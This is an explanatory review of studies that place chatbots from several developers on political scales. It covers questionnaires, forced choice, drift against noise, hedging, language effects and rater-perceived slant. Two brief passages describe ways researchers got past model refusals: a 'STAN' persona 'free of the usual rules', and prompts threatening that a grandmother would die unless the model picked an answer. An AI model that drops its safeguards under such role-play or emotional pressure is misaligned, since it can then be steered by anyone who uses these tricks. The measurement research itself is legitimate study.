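# Political placement of chatbots across developers and model versions: convergence and drift

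## How a chatbot is placed politically, and what would count as convergence or drift

A chatbot's political placement is its position on a political scale, based on its answers to a given set of questions. Researchers published the first placements of ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022. They have since tested models from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama), xAI (Grok) and other companies, and most of these models land left of centre. This raises the questions of why models that different companies train independently land near one another, and whether the placements change as the companies replace their models every few months.

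Findings of convergence or drift depend partly on how political position is measured. Two models can have the same average position and still disagree on most issues, and a model can seem to drift towards the centre when the only change is how often it declines to take a side.

### What a test actually tests

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in very large collections of text. A base model is not good at conversation. For example, it is likely to follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with another question, about Germany (Timoneda 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*).

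Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on prompts paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Then people or another model rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that ranks high (preference optimisation). Human raters follow guidelines, and for political questions someone has to decide what counts as a good answer, including whether the model should offer an opinion at all and which questions have a right answer. A political leaning could therefore come from the base model's training text, from post-training, or from both.

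In the product that the public uses, the developer usually adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes the user's first message, and sometimes filters that block requests or change answers. Programmers can query the model through an API (an interface for software), often without these additions. Tests through the API and the consumer app can therefore give different results even when the model name is the same.

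Comparisons over time pose a similar problem. A version is a named release, such as GPT-4, while a snapshot is a dated copy that stays fixed. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, for example, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested two snapshots each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another team can repeat a test on a snapshot, or on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and know that it is testing the same model. A team that tests through an app can't be sure of this. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations through their consumer apps, twice a day for 30 days. Halfway through, the French company Mistral moved his account to a new interface. From that day the chatbot's scores were milder and its comments three to four times longer, though there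 was little visible sign of the change beyond a renamed option.

### From answers to a position

On a scale from -2 (left) to +2 (right), strong agreement with the statement that the rich are too highly taxed would count as +2, plain agreement as +1, and so on down to -2. The chatbot's placement is its average score over all the statements. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A careful test therefore runs the whole questionnaire many times, and its report should give the spread of the results along with the average. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) used 100 runs for each version.

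How much a model's scores vary across scenarios affects what its average can show. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on 20 role-play scenarios, on a scale from -100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Claude averaged 24.8 with a standard deviation of 13.0, and Grok averaged -7.8 with a standard deviation of 30.8. Dividing each deviation by the square root of 20 gives standard errors of about 2.9 and 6.9. Claude's average is therefore more than eight standard errors from zero, while Grok's is only just over one, too little to call Grok right-leaning on this test. Grok's scores also vary too widely between scenarios to call it a steady moderate.

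The best-known instrument is the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements on six topics, including the economy, religion and sex. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give an economic coordinate, from left to right, and a social coordinate, from libertarian to authoritarian, each between -10 and +10.

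The website does not publish its weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and analysing the resulting coordinates. They found that 18 statements affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis and one has no effect. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other shifts the result by an average of 1.11 points on the economic axis or 0.47 on the social axis, so a few economic answers can visibly change a model's position.

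Debevc and colleagues also show that a position near the centre may mean little, because random answers average out to the origin. They reversed the order of the options and of their labels and averaged the results, so that a habit of picking, say, the first option would cancel out too. Without that step, a model with exactly this habit lands more than four points off centre on the social axis. The smallest model they tested, a one-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma, sat close to the origin. Its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction 50 per cent of the time, as random answers would. For the largest Gemma model the figure was about 70 per cent.

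Voting advice questionnaires offer another way to place a chatbot on the left or right. Before an election, parties answer a list of policy statements, and voters answer the same list to find the party closest to them. If a chatbot's answers match those of left-wing parties, it leans left in that country's terms, and the questionnaire's designers don't have to decide which answers are left-wing. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 such statements from seven European countries. They sampled 30 answers to every prompt, reworded and negated the statements, swapped the order of the options, and counted only the statements on which a model's stance stayed consistent. The larger models matched left-leaning parties overall, favouring environmental protection and a bigger welfare state. A single left-right score would hide that they also favoured law and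 order and had no consistent line on migration or foreign policy.

### Two ways of being close

Convergence here means that models from different developers have similar political placements, even if their placements have always been similar. Models can be similar in their average position or in their issue profile, which is the pattern of their positions on individual issues. Three invented models on the scale from -2 to +2 show how much these two kinds of similarity can differ.

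| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | -2 | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Model B | -1 | 0 | -2 | -1 | -1 |
| Model C | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same average, but B is furthest left on issue 3, the one issue where A is neutral. The correlation coefficient compares the two profiles by subtracting each model's average from its answers and measuring how closely the remainders rise and fall together. It ranges from -1 (opposite patterns) to +1 (the same pattern), and for A and B it is -0.5. C is exactly one point to the right of A on every issue, so the correlation between A and C is 1 even though their averages differ.

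A third measure, the issue-by-issue distance, is the average gap between two models across all issues, ignoring the sign of each gap. It is 1 for A and B and also 1 for A and C, so it cannot distinguish the two situations on its own.

The average is useful for judging the overall slant of political information, but the profile seems more informative about why independent models end up close together. If overlapping training text or similar rating guidelines were pushing the models, one would expect them to be most left-wing on the same issues, whereas an average of -1 could come about in many other ways. A developer who started from a model like A and moved it one step to the right on every issue would get something like C, which still has A's pattern across issues.

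Models with matching profiles can still differ in what else they can be brought to argue. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had models write essays on the compass statements, first by default and then in assigned political roles. By default, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 (from the Chinese company DeepSeek) both scored within a point and a half of the centre on each axis. Across the roles, GPT-4's positions covered 45 per cent of the compass, while DeepSeek-R1's covered about 1 per cent.

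### Drift against noise

Drift is a change in placement over time, measured with the same questions and the same settings, that exceeds the variation between repeated runs. Vasilyev's study is useful here because he wrote the comparison down as formulas. His chatbots scored 40 actions of American presidents from -5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, which is not a left-right scale, but the arithmetic carries over to one. Write v(x, t, i) for a chatbot's score on item x, on day t, in run i. Then

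- noise is the average of |v(x, t, 1) − v(x, t, 2)|, the gap between two runs on the same day;
- drift over d days is the average of |v(x, t + d, i) − v(x, t, j)|, the gap between runs d days apart.

Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini models and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the order of the items each day. Lengthening the gap from one day to 25 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points, excluding Mistral, whose interface changed. Anyone who ran the test once in September and once in October would therefore have found differences of around half a point per item, very little of which would have been due to the passage of time.

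The formulas measure the size of each gap but not its direction, so a model that moves left on some items and right on others shows drift even if its average stays the same. A claim that a model has moved *right* therefore also requires the averages. Researchers often use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a difference. They randomly shuffle the daily results between "before" and "after" many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

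A chatbot's answers may also change because of events in the world. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a fixed survey almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers should stay the same during a campaign from those whose answers should follow events. If answers to the stable questions change, the model or the software around it has probably changed. Answers to the other questions might change only because of the news.

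### Hedging that looks like moderation

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each scored -1 for left, 0 for neutral and +1 for right. In spring it gives 8 left answers and 2 right ones, averaging -0.6. In autumn it gives 4 left, 1 right and 5 neutral, averaging -0.3. Its position-taking rate, the share of answers that take a side instead of refusing, hedging or presenting both views, has fallen from 100 to 50 per cent. This moves the model halfway to the centre on the usual chart, although 80 per cent of the answers that take a side are left-wing in both seasons.

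Something like this happened during Vasilyev's month, when Claude Opus 5 gave many more neutral scores than usual on five days in September 2026. Zeros rose from at most 2.5 per cent of its scores to 8 per cent at one setting and 14 per cent at the other, words of doubt became about twice as frequent in its comments, and the average scores of all four administrations moved towards zero. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released the next version, and Vasilyev could not establish the cause. A researcher who tested only in that week might have reported a more moderate model. Vasilyev also cites Nogueira and colleagues (2026), who found more hedging over time in several developers' chatbots, so the problem is not limited to brief episodes.

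The position-taking rate can depend on who asks. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before they asked about abortion, and Claude took a position for 35 per cent of the strongly conservative users and for almost nobody else. Even-handedness, by contrast, means treating matched requests from opposing sides equally, whatever the model's own stance. A chatbot could write a livelier speech for one side of the gun control debate without ever stating a view, or write both speeches equally well while openly holding an opinion.

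### What happens when nobody forces a choice

Most Political Compass placements rest on forced choice, a prompt format that requires the model to pick one of the offered answers. Röttger and colleagues found this format in 10 of the 12 earlier studies that used the test on language models. They then gave ten models the test's 62 statements and four answer options without telling the models to pick one.

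Three of the four GPT snapshots never picked an option, and the fourth picked one only once. The two Mistral models were the most compliant, but even they failed to choose on at least a quarter of the statements. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the unusable answers and found that only 6 per cent contained an outright refusal, while 63 per cent contained arguments for both sides and 95 per cent contained a remark that an AI has no opinions.

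Researchers also increased the pressure to choose an answer, up to a prompt saying that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 mostly chose an answer under pressure, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. Llama 2 chose when given plain instructions to do so but stopped once the prompt included threats. A forced-choice comparison of these models would therefore have partly measured how readily they choose under pressure.

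The wording of the question also mattered. Röttger and colleagues tested ten near-identical versions. GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9) when asked how it "perceives" a statement and (-3.2, -4.4) when asked to "state" its opinion, a larger gap than the test's own website showed between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. But both models in this part of the study, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, so the direction of their placement was much more stable than its distance from the centre.

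In the last experiment, the same two models had to write free text, such as a blog post on each statement, still with an instruction to take a clear stance. The majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and on 23 for Mistral. The changes were mostly to the right on economic statements and towards the libertarian end on social ones. No majority answer changed from disagreement to agreement, so a general tendency to object in essays may explain some of the shift, and the experiment cannot separate that tendency from politics.

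Later models may be steadier than these old ones, as Röttger and colleagues thought plausible. But in the 2026 tests by Debevc and colleagues, changing only the language of the questionnaire still often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

Forced choice gives complete and comparable data on which way a model goes when it has to pick a side, but doesn't show whether it would take a side unprompted. Leaving the choice open measures how often the model takes a position, but may yield few answers that can be placed politically. Free text is closest to what people ask chatbots for, but it has to be rated, and the rater's errors or leanings affect the result. The rating model that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi used agreed with human judgement on about 90 per cent of essays, which is good, but the remaining disagreement could obscure a small difference between versions.

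A model's questionnaire answers may not predict its behaviour on concrete decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda held between 2021 and 2026. Their votes clustered around the centre, and a model's position on the Swiss voting advice questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes (a rank correlation of -0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Two of the models voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, whichever side had put them forward. This habit of answering No would have appeared as a political position on a left-right scale.

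### Left of whom?

All of these scales need a zero point, and the choice is partly arbitrary. Support for universal health insurance is a left-wing cause in the United States and a mainstream view in Germany. Debevc and colleagues point out that there is no reason to assume the origin of the Political Compass matches the average view of any present-day public, and the test seems to have changed little since 2001. Voting advice questionnaires avoid some of this problem by comparing a model with actual parties, but the result then holds only for one country and one election.

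Researchers can also measure a model against a population. If the average citizen scores -0.5 on a scale from -2 to +2, a model at -1 is one point left of the scale's zero but only half a point left of the citizen. If public opinion later moves to 0, the model will be further left of the public than before, even if none of its answers have changed. A claim about drift therefore needs a fixed reference point, or at least a statement of whether the model or the public moved.

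## Fixed questionnaires given to models from several developers

In January 2023 Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte published one of the first political placements of ChatGPT, in *The political ideology of conversational AI*. They gave ChatGPT 630 statements from European voting advice questionnaires and the Political Compass Test. Its answers overlapped by more than 72 per cent with the positions of Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands, according to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025). On the compass it scored about (-7, -5), well into the left-libertarian quadrant.

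Hartmann and his co-authors also reversed the order, negated the statements, changed the formality and translated the prompts into Spanish. In its review of earlier work, the later study *Personality testing of large language models* describes ChatGPT's views as stable under such changes. But according to Röttger and colleagues, Hartmann's team tried each variation only once, typing the prompts into the ChatGPT website by hand. A month after Hartmann's team, David Rozado used the same manual method and got a position of about (-5, -5). The two results are in the same quadrant, two points apart on the economic axis.

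### Twenty-four models and eleven tests

These early tests covered one company's product. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, extended the comparison to 24 chat models, including GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama 2, several Mistral models and Qwen (from the Chinese company Alibaba). Each model took each of 11 political orientation tests ten times in December 2023 and January 2024. Rozado sent every question in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and he randomly varied the neutral phrases around it. GPT-3.5 matched each reply to one of the test's answer options. Rozado checked a sample of 119 replies himself and agreed with GPT-3.5 on 93 per cent of them.

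On the Political Compass Test the models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis, with a standard deviation of 1.74, and -4.19 on the social axis, with a standard deviation of 1.63. If economic positions follow a normal distribution, about 98 per cent of such models would fall left of zero. Two editions of a party-matching quiz gave a similar picture. In the American edition the models agreed more with the Democrats and Greens than with the Republicans and Libertarians, and in the British edition more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. (Five base models landed near the centre, but many of their answers were incoherent.)

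Rozado's 95 per cent confidence interval for the economic average runs from -4.39 to -3.00. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 24 models as independent observations. Some of them derive from the same base model. OpenHermes 2.5, for example, is a further-trained version of Mistral 7B.

The Nolan Test gave a different result from the other 10 tests. Like the World's Smallest Political Quiz, it has an economic and a personal axis on which 50 is neutral. On the quiz, the models averaged 33 on the economic axis and 71 on the personal axis, which put most of them in its progressive region. On the Nolan Test, they averaged 57 on the personal axis and were indistinguishable from neutral on the economic one, so most of them came out as centrists. Rozado had no explanation for the difference, but it at least shows that the choice of statements can decide whether the same models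 count as left-wing or moderate.

Rozado also replied to Röttger and colleagues, who had compared the Political Compass Test to a spinning arrow. Across ten retakes, a chat model's score typically varied by 6.7 per cent of its average, and results leaned in the same direction across models and tests. This is a good answer to the worry about random variation but, as Rozado accepts, it doesn't address the worry about forced choice.

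The models' ranking is also much less certain than which side of the centre they fall on. Röttger and colleagues shifted GPT-3.5's score on the economic axis by 1.7 points just by rewording the question. That shift is about one standard deviation of the scores of Rozado's 24 models, so a different wording could change the order of many of them without moving any across the centre.

### How closely the answers match

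Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, found the same direction in eight newer models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They replaced the compass's hidden weights with their own scoring. Human annotators and three language models labelled the direction of each statement, and the tested models could only agree or disagree. For each axis, the score reduces to

score = (share of right-wing statements accepted) − (share of left-wing statements accepted).

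The score runs from -1 to +1. A model that agrees with every statement scores 0, so a tendency to agree isn't mistaken for a political position. On the social axis, authoritarian statements replace right-wing ones, and libertarian statements replace left-wing ones.

All eight models scored below zero on both axes, between -0.57 and -0.92 on the economic axis and between -0.25 and -0.81 on the social one. Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 tied at -0.917 on the economic axis. That score means each took the left-wing side about 96 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of statement. Any two of them must therefore have given the same answer on roughly 92 per cent of the economic statements or more, so their yes-or-no answers are similar on individual issues as well as on average. They could still differ widely in how strongly they agree or disagree, since mild and emphatic agreement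 count the same.

American survey questions produce a looser grouping. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, compared 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, topic by topic and without asking them to play a political character. In the 2024 preprint of that paper, Peng and colleagues took most of their questions from the 2024 pilot of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Four topics divide the American parties sharply: the presidential election, immigration, abortion, and which party handles which issue better. The researchers asked each question ten times, shuffled the answer options and coded the answers as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. They then calculated

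- direction: D = (N_Dem − N_Rep) / N_total;
- inconsistency: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each of the three categories;
- weighted score: D × (1 − H / log₂ 3).

A model that gives ten pro-Democrat answers scores 1. One that gives six pro-Democrat and four neutral answers has a D of 0.6 and an H of 0.97, so its weighted score is 0.23. Mixed answers bring the score much closer to zero even when none favours the Republicans, so a low score can come from moderation, hedging or inconsistency.

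The average over the 41 models with enough valid answers also happened to be 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Peng and colleagues classed ten models as left-leaning (above 0.4), 19 as centre-left and 12 as centre-right (between -0.4 and 0). None scored below -0.4. These results support a general lean to the left, but nearly a third of the models scored below zero, whereas the compass results were unanimous.

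Google's models scored too differently on this test to be given a single position. Two of its open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B (-0.39) and Gemma 2 9B (-0.37), were the furthest right, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.80. Only Claude 3 Sonnet and the Shanghai AI Lab's InternLM2.5 20B scored higher, both with 1.00.

Peng and colleagues also asked about less divisive topics, such as climate change, discrimination and foreign policy, and sorted 34 models into four clusters by how much concern or knowledge they showed. A model's party lean was only loosely related to its cluster. The cluster with the highest concern about discrimination, for instance, contained both centre-left and centre-right models. The party a model favours on abortion or immigration is therefore only a rough guide to its other positions.

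### Disputes outside American politics

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, mostly about Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. Four of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and GPT-5), and the others were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance.

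The paper's introduction lists eight issues on which all the models lean the same way, but its detailed results list 11. Every model gave the same answer to all three wordings on only five of these: equal rights for women, the unfair treatment of workers in the Gulf states, the abuses of the kafala system (which ties migrant workers to an employer), the oppression of Palestinians, and the promotion of democracy as good foreign policy. Agreement on women's equal rights is weak evidence of political convergence, because few developers would release a model that answered no. The other shared answers don't all belong to one political camp, since they describe American foreign policy as imperialist but also favor promoting democracy abroad.

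GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair of models to take the same stance on all 24 issues. Models from different developers disagreed most visibly on China and on territorial disputes.

| Issue | Stance of most models | Models with the opposite stance |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for minority rights in China | Critical of China | DeepSeek |
| Human rights violations in Xinjiang | Critical of China | DeepSeek |
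| China's claims in the South China Sea | Critical of China | DeepSeek |
| China's artificial islands | Critical of China | DeepSeek, Mistral |
| China's rule over Tibet | Critical of China | DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemini |
| Kuril Islands | Japan | DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Crimea | Ukraine | Mistral |

DeepSeek supported the Chinese government on all five Chinese issues. On the question about Xinjiang, it dismissed the allegations of abuse as unfounded and politically motivated. The developer's country is an obvious explanation, but it can't explain why Mistral, a French model, often took the same side. Mistral 7B was the least stable of the nine models and reversed its stance on 11 issues when only the wording changed, so its answers may be weak evidence about its developer.

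On general left-right questionnaires, DeepSeek looks similar to other models. It tied with the two Llama models on Löhr and colleagues' economic scale. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found that every model leaned left, with DeepSeek-R1 at the median. Peng and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a developer's region and a model's partisan lean, and centre-right was the most common category among the American models.

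These results are compatible if the developer's country mainly affects questions on which its government has an official line. A score based on taxes, welfare and abortion would then not show the difference. The evidence for this is limited, since Alali and colleagues tested only one Chinese model. They also used DeepSeek's own API, so filters around the model, as well as its training, could have affected its answers.

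Alali and colleagues then tested whether the models' stances would change using four methods. They added an argument against the model's stance, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question ("justified" became "unjustified"), or asked in the languages of the countries concerned. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance stayed the same under all four methods. Grok-3-mini's stance changed on only five issues and Mistral's on 19. DeepSeek kept its pro-government stance on four of the five Chinese issues, but two of the methods changed its answer on Xinjiang. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the researchers let the wording of the models' answers vary fairly freely. They did not measure how often a stance changes when the same prompt is repeated.

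### Is the agreement an effect of English?

Among the seven models that could answer the translated prompts, switching the language changed 30 stances, while an opposing argument changed 27. This comparison slightly understates the effect of language because the translations covered only 18 of the 24 issues, though seven of those issues came in two languages and a change in either counted. On these seven issues, 37 per cent of stances reversed between the two languages. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured Greece in the Aegean dispute when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

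A territorial dispute is an extreme case, since the texts in each language are likely to favour the side that speaks it. Gurgurov and colleagues tested the effect of language on the Political Compass Test, which exists in many official translations. They gave seven open-weight models the test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the prompt. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families, the last of which is made by the Canadian company Cohere.

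Nearly every model took some of its most left-libertarian positions in English, but the larger models mostly stayed left-libertarian in other languages too. Aya Expanse 32B's positions in almost all 14 languages formed a tight left-libertarian cluster, while those of the 8B version were spread over several quadrants. Positions in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian departed most from the general pattern, and the 8B version's position in Turkish was in the authoritarian-right quadrant.

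Part of that scatter may come from the format. Gurgurov and colleagues always listed "strongly disagree" first, and all their models chose the two "disagree" options slightly more often than the others. Debevc and colleagues calculated that always picking the first option moves a model about four points towards the authoritarian end when that option is "strongly disagree". A small model that falls back on the first option in a language it handles badly would therefore score as more authoritarian for no political reason. This would not explain a move to the economic right.

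English-only tests exaggerate the lean of some commercial models as well. When Löhr and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the questionnaire in Czech, it moved right by 0.49 on the economic scale and by 0.57 towards the authoritarian end of the social one, which removed 60 per cent of its economic lean and 78 per cent of its social lean. The Llama models hardly moved. In *Large Means Left*, the average leftward score was only slightly higher in English (15.0 per cent) than in German (13.5 per cent). Testing in English seems to explain some of the models' distance from the centre, more for some models than for others, but not why they lean in the same direction.

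The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) may matter as much as the language. In *Large Means Left*, the average leftward score rose from 9 per cent for models with seven or eight billion parameters to 14 per cent at 32 billion and 22 per cent for larger ones. Peng and colleagues found no significant effect of size, though their test used only three broad political categories and 30 open-weight models.

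Debevc and colleagues found that small models gave near-random answers, which could plausibly explain the trend. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of economic answers that pointed left rose from 55 per cent in the smallest model they tested to 67 per cent in the largest. Larger models may therefore appear further left because they respond more reliably to the content of the statements, whether or not they have a stronger leaning. Comparisons of developers should match models by size, because otherwise a company that contributes several tiny models will look moderate.

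### Missing answers and familiar questions

All these placements exclude replies that researchers could not use, and some models produce many more of those than others. In Rozado's tests, GPT-4 gave invalid replies 33 per cent of the time and Claude Instant 31 per cent, often saying that they had no political preferences. One Gemini model gave invalid replies less than 1 per cent of the time. Rozado repeated a failed question up to ten times, so GPT-4's position includes answers that it gave only after declining. He also ran the tests without the closing request to pick an option, with a lower randomness setting and a higher limit on answer length. The average share of invalid replies rose from 11 to 20 per cent, but the chat models' positions barely changed.

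Peng and colleagues also found that open-weight models gave usable answers 76 per cent of the time and closed models 45 per cent. If a model failed to answer, the researchers told it to play a character called STAN, who was free of the usual rules. They considered this harmless because answers were similar with and without this prompt (cosine similarity was above 0.9 for most models). But this measure is close to 1 for almost any two lists of positive numbers. Scores of (3, 3, 4, 3, 4.5) and (4, 4, 2, 3, 4.5) on five topics have a similarity of 0.95, although they differ on three of the five. Missing answers could also affect the extremes of the ranking, because a model can reach 1.00 more easily if it answers only a few questions.

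Refusals vary by language too. Llama 3.1 8B gave more than 50 times as many unusable answers in Russian as in English, while the Qwen models almost always complied. A difference between two languages or developers can therefore partly reflect which questions each model answered.

Forced choice does not seem to create the lean by itself. Debevc and colleagues had models write a free answer in English and then pick the option that matched it. Compared with choosing directly, this moved the average position 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points closer to the libertarian end. However, only 12 prompt settings per model were comparable, and both shifts could be due to chance. The models still had to pick an option, so the experiment does not show how often they would have taken a side without being required to.

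Familiarity with the test is harder to rule out. The Political Compass Test was online long before developers trained these models, and articles about ChatGPT's results on it have been online since early 2023. A newer model may have learned from its training text what the test is and how chatbots usually score. In Debevc and colleagues' experiments, most runs moved slightly towards the centre when the prompt said the statements came from a political test, which suggests that recognising the test can affect the answers.

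Newer or less familiar questions are a partial remedy. Models still leaned left on Peng and colleagues' survey items, but less than on the compass. Familiar statements could account for some of that difference, but so could the topics, the choice of models and a scoring formula that pulls inconsistent answers towards zero, all of which changed at the same time.

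## Free-text answers rated by users, reporters and other models

A chatbot asked about the death penalty usually writes a paragraph, which may argue for one side, set out both, or set out both and still favour one. Researchers have had members of the public, a newspaper reporter and other language models rate the political leaning of such answers.

### How slanted the answers look to Americans

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring perceived slant*, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to about 10,000 Americans. The topics included gun control, school vouchers, tariffs and birthright citizenship. Raters compared two answers at a time. They said which was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances,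 study finds*. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, or 18 each. If the researchers spread the pairs evenly, each model's answer to each question appeared in about 500 comparisons.

A model's slant score is the average of these judgements, with negative values for a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored -0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro -0.02. If each judgement counts as -1 (Democratic slant), 0 (no slant) or +1 (Republican slant), o3's score means that judgements of a Democratic slant outnumbered those of a Republican one by 17 percentage points. The slant was consistent across topics, with raters seeing a Democratic slant in o3's answers on 27 of the 30 and no slant on the other three. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they saw no slant on 21 topics, a Democratic one on six and a Republican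 one on three.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek also fell between OpenAI and Google. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

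On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect only Republican distrust of technology companies.

Raters placed an Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty on the left. It argued for abolition on the grounds of fairness and the value of life, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. They rated a Google model's answer neutral after it described the disagreement and gave strong arguments for both sides. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that raters placed an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right. So models from different developers can lean in different directions on a single issue even when nearly all of them lean left on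 average.

Hall's essay also describes a second round of ratings, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models and Gemini the only one without a noticeable slant to the left. Grok's move from second most left-leaning to most left-leaning is weak evidence of drift, because the second round covered a different set of models.

Perceived slant depends on the rater's idea of the political middle, and these raters had an American one. It is also separate from accuracy. Hall told Harrison that a factually correct answer may not look neutral and that an answer may look neutral but be wrong.

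### How often a model takes a side, and which side

A year later, the *Washington Post* reused the questions with six newer models, querying them through their APIs with a limit of 30 words per answer (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A single reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. One of the models was Arya, from the right-wing social media site Gab, which advertises it as conservative.

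The first three columns of the table below give the result as a percentage of 30 answers. The last two are calculated from them.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Takes one side | Left share of one-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 3 | 17 | 83 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 7 | 23 | 77 | 91 |
| Arya | 50 | 3 | 47 | 53 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 0 | 57 | 43 | 100 |
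| Grok 4.3 | 40 | 33 | 27 | 73 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 0 | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Five of the six models took the left's side in more than 90 per cent of their one-sided answers. These five differ mainly in how often they gave one-sided answers, from 7 per cent of the time for Gemini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.5. A ranking by left-only answers therefore mostly reflects how often each model took a side.

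Grok, the exception, took a side almost as often as DeepSeek, but 12 of its one-sided answers were on the left and ten on the right. Subtracting the right-only share from the left-only share gives Grok and Gemini the same net score, 7 points to the left, although Gemini argued for one side in only two answers and Grok in 22. A single left-right average would have made them look like the two most similar models in the test.

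Thirty questions are too few for fine comparisons. Claude and Arya, for example, differ by only two left-only answers. Schaul writes that Arya gave left-leaning answers 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, but the shares in the table imply 15 times. Either ratio means little because Arya gave only one right-leaning answer. To check for random variation, the newspaper asked every question five times and had a small open-weight OpenAI model classify the answers. The shares stayed fairly stable.

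The 30-word limit is a bigger problem because it leaves little room for a second point of view. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the critic repeated the test and then removed the restrictions step by step. OpenAI had told the newspaper that it could not replicate the findings, but the critic obtained similar results with the published prompt. The table shows the percentage of left-only answers.

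| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Without the word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| Without the whole system prompt | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8 | 0.0 |

The rest of the system prompt included instructions to use ninth-grade language and not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* suggests that the word "essay" may invite a one-sided argument, but the differences in results between versions of that instruction were within the margin of error.

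For the last row, the author kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded the question of whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The newspaper counted opposition to conquest as left-leaning, although many conservatives share it.

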